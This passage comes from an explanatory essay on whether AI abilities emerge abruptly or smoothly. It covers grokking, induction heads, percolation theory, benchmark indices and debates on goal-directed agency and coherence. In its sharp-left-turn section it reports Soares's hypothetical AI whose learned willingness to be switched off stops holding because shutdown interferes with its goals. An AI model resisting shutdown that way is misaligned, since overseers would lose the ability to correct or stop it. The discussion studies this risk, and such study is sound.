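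For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its error on new problems stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall because the network was gradually switching to the trigonometric method. Performance on new problems jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000. By then the general method was in place, and weight decay, a standard technique that pushes a network's internal numbers to be smaller, was removing the memorised answers.

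The right measurement would therefore have given warning thousands of passes ahead, but nobody could have made it in advance because it required knowing the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier snapshots. Fermi could extrapolate from his readings to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical, whereas Nanda and colleagues say they have no general notion of criticality that would let them predict when a network will change.

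Grokking also depends on how the network is trained. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where Power and colleagues had discovered it. Grokking may be rare in ordinary language training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models' internal representations of numbers improve smoothly from the start, and attributes this to the constant supply of varied text, which leaves no fixed set of examples to memorise.

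### Induction heads

Language models also undergo a sudden change as they learn. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use in predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

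Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using context. Before the change, on a geometric average, they gave the 500th token of a text less than 16% more probability than the 50th. Afterwards, they gave it about 50% more. The change also left a visible bump in the training loss, the average error in predicting the next token.

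In small models, the heads clearly cause much of this improvement. Removing them greatly reduces the models' use of context, and a design change that lets one-layer models form the heads produces the improvement in those models too. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and some of it rests on only 15 snapshots per training run. Yin and Steinhardt later found that different heads account for most of the learning from worked examples in a prompt.

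The timing is surprisingly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training updates before the heads appear:

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here *B* is the number of texts in each update and *C* is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the heads should appear after about 2,800 updates, and with 512 such texts, after about 780. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timings in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. So induction heads appear suddenly during training but not as models grow, except in the step from one layer to two.

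Aoyama and colleagues also found a threshold in the training text. The heads form only if words recur often enough and the same word follows each one reliably enough. The heads' strength rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum as that reliability increases about 2.3-fold, according to their fitted curve.

Simplified models can mispredict how text length affects when an induction head appears. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the time this takes in a minimal version of the task grows with the square of the text length. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on natural text, doubling the length instead cuts the number of updates by about a third, probably because longer texts contain more repetition and give the model more tokens per update.

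### A percolation model of skills

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) offer a theory with a calculable critical point. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity's class determines which properties it can have, much as in ordinary speech a man can walk but a telephone can't. The training sentences paired each entity with only some of the properties in its class, and the researchers tested whether the network would infer that the others were allowed too.

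The theory treats entities and properties as nodes, and links any two that have appeared together in training. The control variable, meaning the input that changes, is the share *p* of possible pairs that have appeared. The order parameter, meaning the quantity that reveals the new structure, is the size of the largest connected cluster. If there are *E* entities and *K* properties, each entity has about *pK* links, and each of those properties leads to about *pE* other entities. Going from entity to entity therefore multiplies the number of nodes by *p*²*EK*, and a giant cluster forms when this reaches 1:

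$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

A class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its critical point is about 0.25%, or roughly 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs. Above that point, chains of shared properties connect many entities to properties they have never appeared with.

Because new pairs accumulate during training, the theory predicts that the transition will take twice as long to arrive if the language has four times as many properties. The network's ability to match entities with properties followed this rule, but the time it took to start unscrambling sentences grew with the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties made it take eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues can't yet explain this.

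Even where the theory works, the change at the threshold is gradual. The largest cluster grows continuously from zero, as in the random graphs described earlier. In the experiment, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time and reached 30–35%, so the curve bent upwards without jumping. The theory also doesn't specify how often a pair must appear before the network learns it, so it predicts how the threshold moves but not the training step at which the network reaches it.

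The same network did make a real leap at about step 1,000, when it went from almost never choosing subjects, verbs and objects that fit together to almost always doing so. The percolation model doesn't cover that leap.

### Testing for a real transition

Whether a network learns a skill abruptly can depend on the formula it uses to distribute attention. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) solves a model of the first half of an induction head, the part that copies the previous token. The control variable is the number of training examples. Two order parameters measure how much the head attends to all tokens equally and how much it attends to the previous one. With softmax, the standard formula, the best solution switches abruptly to copying at about 300 examples, and the error drops at once. With a simpler linear formula, the head first starts attending to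 all tokens equally, at a continuous transition, and then gradually shifts to copying. Ordinary training of small networks confirmed the transition.

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found that a model switches from attending to words by position to attending to them by meaning as the number of training examples per dimension of the data increases. Their proof assumes an infinitely large system.

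For real networks, the best test is whether the transition sharpens as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They used addition problems in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, raising that limit as high as 397, and did 50 training runs for each setting. The control variable was the share of problems in the training set, and the order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few patterns.

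The transition narrowed around a share of about 0.4 as the problems grew. Differences between runs peaked there, and the peak grew with problem size, which is strong evidence that the transition is more than a steep curve. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether it is continuous or a jump. They enlarged the problem but kept the same small network, so their result is not evidence that grokking sharpens in larger networks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares networks with 0.82 million to 85 million parameters, but calls its test underpowered because it covers only three levels of weight decay.

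### Luck between training runs

Two networks with the same design and data can learn different skills because they start from different random numbers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this explains many apparent jumps in capability as models grow. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random starts at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually.

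Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and a 41% chance of seeing an irregular pattern, such as success that appears, vanishes and returns. Neither result would show that the chance of success rises steadily with size.

Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No run with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, but at three layers some runs did very well. This true threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

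A similar split appeared in Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. Researchers made 80 copies of the model, each with a randomly reset final layer, and retrained them on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one of which still failed. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of random guessing or better. A model three times as large had no failing group at 10%. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. However, the skill that jumped was mostly the ability to follow a format, which is much narrower than general reasoning.

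Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance similarly affects when models acquire skills. They studied ten training runs of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the right answer stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved snapshot and the next. The jump came at different points in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

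Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a snapshot just after a leap into one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning where to attend had been the bottleneck. They also built an artificial task that helps explain why the leaps are sudden. Each answer depends on whether three particular binary digits out of sixteen add up to an odd or an even number. Attending to only two of the three is no better than guessing, so partial progress doesn't reduce the network's error. The error fell in separate drops as the network learned each rule. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right digits, it learned the task smoothly and almost instantly.

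Some changes depend less on a model's random start. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their set-ups with three random starts each, induction heads appeared at nearly the same point in training every time. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that Pythia models pass through the same broad phases of training whatever their random start.

### From training runs to calendar time

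The table compares how much the input must grow to complete some of these changes.

| Input | Change | Growth in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Grokking of division | About 10 times |
| Training time | Grokking of addition | 1.5 times |
| Training time | Formation of induction heads | 2 times |
| Reliability of repetition in the text | Strength of induction heads from 10% to 90% | 2.3 times |
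| Share of multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5 copies go from mostly failing to all following the format | About 4 times |
| Number of training examples | Copying with softmax attention | None (a true jump) |

A jump during training can take only minutes. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over three months, the 2.5 billion tokens in which induction heads form take about twenty minutes to process. This happens in the laboratory, near the start of a run, and users use only the finished model. But such jumps matter for safety testing, because tests on an early snapshot may miss a skill that forms later in the same run.

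The difference between one finished model and the next matters most to the public, and it depends on how developers change size, data and training methods. If developers doubled the share of some kind of data every year, a transition that spans a fourfold increase in that share would take two years. They might still release one model without the skill and the next with it, and some of that difference could be luck.

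### From single skills to broad ability

Induction heads are the best evidence here that one internal change can have wide effects, since they help with any text that repeats itself. Lubana and colleagues' network also improved at several tasks shortly after its jump at step 1,000. A jump in general ability could work the same way if many demanding skills depended on one missing structure, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. But induction heads form in the first 1–2% of a large model's training, and Olsson and colleagues' measure of context use then stays nearly constant for the rest of the run. None of these experiments found a comparable structure that forms late and enables advanced skills, but they can't rule one out because their networks were far smaller than today's leading models.

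Within a single training run, some skills can appear abruptly while others develop gradually. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) finds that a model picked up some distinctions between individual words abruptly, but learned syntax and the combined meaning of several words gradually. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, cites language models of another type in which a syntactic attention pattern appeared within a short window of training.

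Sudden changes in narrow skills may be common. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that breakthroughs occur frequently throughout training but are hidden by the smooth overall loss. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that a breakthrough in one skill can have little effect on overall loss. Retrained copies of the same model split into two groups on multiple-choice questions, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

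## Why totals over many tasks stay smooth

The main statistical argument for gradual change is that totals over many tasks hide sudden gains in single skills, just as a network's overall loss does. Even if every task has a sharp threshold, the thresholds probably lie at different levels, so the number of tasks AI can do will rise smoothly.

### Adding up thresholds

Suppose every task has a perfectly sharp threshold. A system can then do exactly the tasks whose thresholds lie below its level, so the curve for the total is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. The curve is steep only where many thresholds lie close together.

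Suppose 1,000 tasks have thresholds spread evenly across six tenfold increases in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). With each tenfold increase, models can do about 167 more tasks. Now suppose that half of the tasks instead depend on one shared skill, which appears during the fourth tenfold increase.

| Tenfold increases so far | Tasks solved, separate thresholds | Tasks solved, half waiting on one skill |
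|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 83 |
| 2 | 333 | 167 |
| 3 | 500 | 250 |
| 4 | 667 | 833 |
| 5 | 833 | 917 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The shared skill adds 500 tasks at once, compared with the usual 83 per tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is about six years of progress, which would be a shock but less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. If the shared skill goes from 10% to 90% reliability as effective compute triples, the tasks arrive over nearly six months rather than overnight.

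How smooth the total is depends on the number of independent thresholds, which may be much smaller than the number of tasks. If 1,000 tasks have separate thresholds scattered at random across six tenfold increases in scale, each increase adds an average of 167 tasks, give or take 12. If the tasks instead come in 20 groups of 50, and each group shares a single threshold, the average is still 167, but the typical variation rises to 83.

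### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use this idea to explain why the loss of language models falls so smoothly as they grow. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the chance that a piece of text calls on the *k*th skill is proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). If each missing skill costs the same amount of error wherever the text needs it, the avoidable error after *n* skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills still missing:

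$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, so error falls with size at the same exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in six Pythia models. At that rate, doubling a network's size removes about 6% of its avoidable error. Learning the thousandth skill removes less than 0.01% of what is left, which is too little to notice in the total.

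They showed the effect with 500 odd-or-even puzzles like the one Baherwani and colleagues used, with some puzzles appearing far more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average error across all the puzzles fell smoothly.

The theory fits real language less well. As the Pythia models grew, their error on a few words dropped suddenly at one size, but their error on most words fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, though they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same internal mechanisms. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicted 1.08. *Physics of Skill Learning*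 (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training.

The theory would also explain why performance jumps on some tasks and not others. If a task depends on skills 10,000 to 11,000 in the learning order, the network will go from almost always failing it to solving it while growing by 10%. Performance on a task whose skills range from number 100 to number 100,000 will improve gradually over a thousandfold increase in size.

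But the theory treats skills as independent, and Michaud and colleagues note that a hierarchy might be more realistic. If many skills required the same prerequisite, they could all appear soon after it. Training loss is also a poor measure of a skill's importance, since it weights each skill by how often it is needed to predict ordinary text. A rare skill with great economic value would hardly affect the loss curve.

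### No single human level

A threshold could also come from competition with people. An employer may have little use for an AI slightly worse than a worker but could give the job to one slightly better, so a small gain in ability might produce a large jump in economic value.

AI Impacts considers this argument weak. Human skill varies, so AI will overtake some workers well before others. The gap between person and machine also varies from task to task, so AI is unlikely to overtake even one worker all at once. The main exception is when someone must hire either the person or the machine for the whole job. AI Impacts would reconsider if human ability turned out to vary very little on some dimension that matters everywhere.

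A related argument for sudden jumps is that a machine's skills are uneven. By the time a driverless car is safe enough for every road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers do with navigation software. But some strengths, such as a computer's reaction speed, can't be passed on to a human driver.

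Recent results that Wiblin compares in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* support the claim that the gap varies by task. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified professional tasks, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although the later graders were AI systems. Yet Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of the month-long assignments in AA-Briefcase. In a simulated vending-machine business, leading models made around $10,000, while the test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.

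AI overtook professionals on one kind of work within about a year but remained far behind them on another. There was no single moment when AI overtook workers whose jobs include both kinds.

### Fast benchmarks and a steady index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises with its ability along a logistic curve, reaching 50% when ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have none in common. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Although the fit used no dates, the estimated ability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

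How steeply scores on a benchmark rise depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them. If going from 10% to 90% on a benchmark takes 4.4 units of ability, and ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the rise takes eight years. On a benchmark eight times as steep, it takes one year. An index that includes both benchmarks could still rise at a constant rate.

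Scores on a single benchmark can rise quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, originally a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro, released that October, scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The rise from 10% to 90% took about ten months. Meanwhile, the index rose 15 points in the year to June 2026, close to its usual pace.

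A logistic curve explains only part of that speed. If the odds of solving a problem had kept growing as they did up to March, the September score would have been about 79%. The difference could reflect faster progress, extra work on mathematics, or changes to the test. Epoch AI had since revised Tier 4, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults that affected earlier scores. OpenAI also has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those OpenAI had not seen.

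The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

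The score nearly doubled from 21% to 41%, which on a logistic curve equals only about four months of progress at the average pace since October 2025. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take about 17 months, compared with ten months for Tier 4. That is very fast for a broad measure of paid work, so people can have little time to adapt even when the total rises smoothly.

### Has the index accelerated?

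Growth in the index has sped up once, around when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

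The jump was small by AI Impacts' measure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record from June 2024 until OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months. It took less than three, so the discontinuity was about ten months. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about o1-mini's score, the discontinuity could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13 months.

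The steeper trend made more difference than the jump. The best score rose by 26 points over the next 21 months, when the older pace would have added about 10. The exact timing of the change is less clear. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress nearly doubled starting in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out.

Anthropic's own version of the index shows a later jump. According to Wiblin, Claude Mythos Preview brought six months of progress in three, but the pace seemed to return to normal over the next two months. Wiblin favors size as the explanation, since Mythos may have about five times as many parameters as its predecessors. If so, similar jumps should follow whenever a company trains its largest model yet.

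Outsiders may learn of the next acceleration late. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment, METR's figure for Anthropic's recent trend was higher than the company's own, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

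### When averaging fails

An average over many tasks rises smoothly if the tasks have different thresholds and the input they share rises gradually. If that input jumps, every task that depends on it can improve at once. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) finds that AI abilities have much in common. Across twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between scores was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation among 96 versions of leading models. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, partly because better data and training raise newer models' scores on every test.

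These correlations suggest that a new technique which raises the ability common to the benchmarks will raise most scores together, as reasoning did. They don't show that the thresholds coincide. In the method used by Ho and colleagues, one ability drives every score, so all benchmarks would rank models in the same order even if some benchmarks were far harder than others.

Thresholds can also cluster because one training method suits a whole class of tasks. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but the test for acceleration was weak because there was only about a year of earlier data.

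Tasks that are hard to check could form another cluster that depends on one missing skill, like the 500 tasks in the example. In 2025 some critics thought AI agents would need a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, before they could do significant work. Wiblin saw no progress toward any such advance before programmers began handing whole projects to agents that December. More computing power and training seem to have been enough. This is evidence against a single missing skill in programming, but weaker evidence against one in running a business, which AI still does badly.

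Averaging also fails to smooth the total when one task has much of the weight. If that task accounts for half the total's value, the total jumps when AI learns to do it, however widely the other thresholds are spread. Programming may have had a milder effect of this kind. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, so it nearly tripled in six months. The rent for a 2022 AI chip rose by half after December, although the price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year for a decade. Over roughly the same six months, the index rose by about 7 points, in line with its existing trend.

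AI research could outweigh every other task, because progress in it could speed up progress in the rest. But research itself consists of many tasks, and AI is much better at writing code than at choosing what to investigate. If automating each task speeds up the whole, research will accelerate in stages. If the tasks that people still do limit the overall pace, most of the gain could come when the last of them is automated.

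## Whether goal-directed agency appears all at once

A machine can't run a year-long project if it plans well but forgets the plan after an hour, or if it remembers everything but never notices its own mistakes. Some writers therefore expect planning, memory and self-correction to add little until they combine into an agent that reliably pursues goals. Agency would then be a skill that many tasks require, so its arrival would be visible even in a total score across thousands of tasks.

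The claim that goal-directed agency appears all at once could be about a system's competence at long plans, its coherence (how well its choices fit the pursuit of one consistent set of goals), or its strategy. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI's best strategy can flip from waiting to acting after a small rise in its chance of success, even if its abilities grow smoothly.

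### Deep patterns

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky debated how closely intelligence and agency are linked. Ngo thought developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic. GPT-3, then a leading language model, could already do various reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently hard problems require "deep problem-solving patterns", which search for whatever leads to a wanted result. A system that learned such patterns for science could apply them to almost anything else. He compared a system that could use them only for science to one that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones.

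Yudkowsky allowed for some exceptions, such as a shallow system that might prove a hard theorem by memorising many patterns and searching widely. Science worried him more, because scientists form hypotheses about the real world and must plan experiments to tell them apart. He also gave a rough estimate of less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if someone ran it on more hardware.

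Ngo answered that a system can have more or less ability to pursue goals, depending on its training. He imagined an agent that runs scientific experiments well for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to use long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought the amount of ability mattered less than the underlying machinery. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been about as hard as making a hundred million.

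The vaccine example describes a real threshold, but only for a product that is useless until every part exists. Some problems that seemed to require a full set of capabilities turned out not to. Ngo points out in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems solved chess and other "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the claim is the "sharp left turn", which Soares describes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team's AI will start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being specifically trained for its most impressive feats. He expects the training that made it safe to stop working at the same point.

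He illustrates it with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. They learn to follow instructions, to let certain characters switch them off, and to answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. What it has learned about thinking accurately carries over to new domains, but its willingness to be switched off does not, because being switched off would interfere with nearly any goal.

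Soares explains the difference with what he calls a capabilities well. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think from many tasks, much as a person can learn the same arithmetic from many piles of apples, so training pulls systems towards general competence from many directions. Nothing comparable pulls their goals towards those of their developers. The turn does not require an AI to improve itself, although self-improvement could cause it.

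This argument supports a claim about where AI systems will end up more strongly than a claim about how fast they will get there, since a well with gently sloping sides also leads to the bottom. Soares remarks that a mind needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things, and that people are still a long way from the bottom. This suggests that partial progress is worth a great deal. He relies mainly on the example of human evolution to argue that the change would be abrupt.

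A commenter on the essay grants that accurate thinking and coherent goal pursuit may share a deep structure, but asks why they should arrive together. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, yet the vast energy supply that came with the industrial revolution did not let people manufacture matter in vast amounts, because the conversion rate makes that impossible in practice. Someone who knew beforehand only that the two were equivalent might have predicted otherwise. AI could likewise become superhuman at science well before it became coherent in pursuing goals, or well after.

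*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI.

Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. He can't specify those levels beforehand and only hopes to recognise them. He expects little further evidence in advance, so he concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. His threshold has no measurable input, so it can't be used to make a forecast like Fermi's.

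### Long plans

Goal-directed agency can emerge gradually even if it needs several parts to work at once. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task only if its planning, memory and self-correction all work, that each works on the same share of tasks, and that their failures are independent. The agent succeeds on 10% of tasks when each part works on 46% of them, and on 90% when each works on 97%. Each part therefore has to become about twice as reliable, and the agent gets visibly better along the way. A sudden leap is more likely if planning and self-correction are already nearly perfect and a single invention supplies the missing memory.

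So far, agents have improved gradually at long tasks. On METR's measurements, the best models can handle tasks of roughly a week, the length at which Ngo's imagined agent lost track. That length grew through repeated doublings rather than in a single jump, although self-correction and the use of memory must have improved a great deal over the same period.

Yudkowsky's most concrete reason to expect a leap was Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then worked on passages of about 4,000. He said that after seeing this tenfold extension, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. If an agent could suddenly stay on task for ten times the length of its training tasks, the gain would equal about a year of progress at the recent pace, and a hundredfold gain would equal about two years. Either would shock anyone planning around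 the trend, but would be too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

### What the coherence theorems show

A more abstract argument is that capable agents will become coherent because incoherence makes them lose resources. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. Someone can trade it a cherry for its apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana, charging a cent each time. The agent ends up with the apple it started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this sequence of trades a money pump.

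The theorem that people cite most in this connection is by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
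- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y, and Y better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function *U* over outcomes represents its preferences, so that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

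$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(o_i)$$

Here the lottery *L* gives outcome *oᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*. The theorem defines a coherent agent exactly, but it doesn't cover exploitation and gives no reason why training should produce such an agent.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish that claim, but they need extra assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of these is probably false.

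His example concerns completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and may still be unable to after a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, any small bonus would decide it. Suppose an agent with such a gap in its preferences swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the same egg with a dollar less. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under that policy, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up the egg, and it keeps the album.

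If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the coming offers and can think ahead, this policy never makes it act against its preferences. So an agent can violate completeness indefinitely without being exploited. The best money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems* disproves the general claim that any strategy which doesn't maximise utility could be strictly improved. Grace argued in a 2022 essay that the forces pushing AI towards coherent goals are of unknown strength, and may be too weak to make it as goal-directed as the usual accounts of danger require.

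AI may still become coherent, since cyclical preferences handicap a trader and developers have good reason to train them away. But the losses from incoherence rise gradually, as a measure in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) illustrates. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone can place bets that make it lose 5 cents per dollar staked, whatever the weather. If its two figures add up to 101% instead of 110%, it loses half a cent. The loss shrinks in proportion to the inconsistency, so the pressure to avoid it creates no threshold at which coherence suddenly becomes advantageous.

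### How consistent models' preferences are

Economists have a similar graded test for contradictions in buying decisions, such as choosing one basket of goods when another was affordable and later choosing the second when the first cost less. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, and a score of 0.997 means that tightening the budgets by 0.3% would remove them. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such tests in 2023, and that its average scores exceeded 0.997 on choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. People in comparable experiments scored lower.

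GPT-3.5 could complete almost no long tasks, so near-perfect consistency in simple choices came well before competence as an agent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two appear together. However, the consistency tests were easy, with only two goods and few budgets. Consistency also depends on the prompt. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as experts, such as economists, made their choices substantially less consistent.

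The broadest test of models' preferences is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly. Then they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

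$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for *x* is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more the choices resemble those of an agent with one set of values.

The fit improved steadily as models grew. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples of options, but the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues call this decline sharp, but their evidence is a trend across models ranked by score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and they identify no level at which the cycles suddenly vanish.

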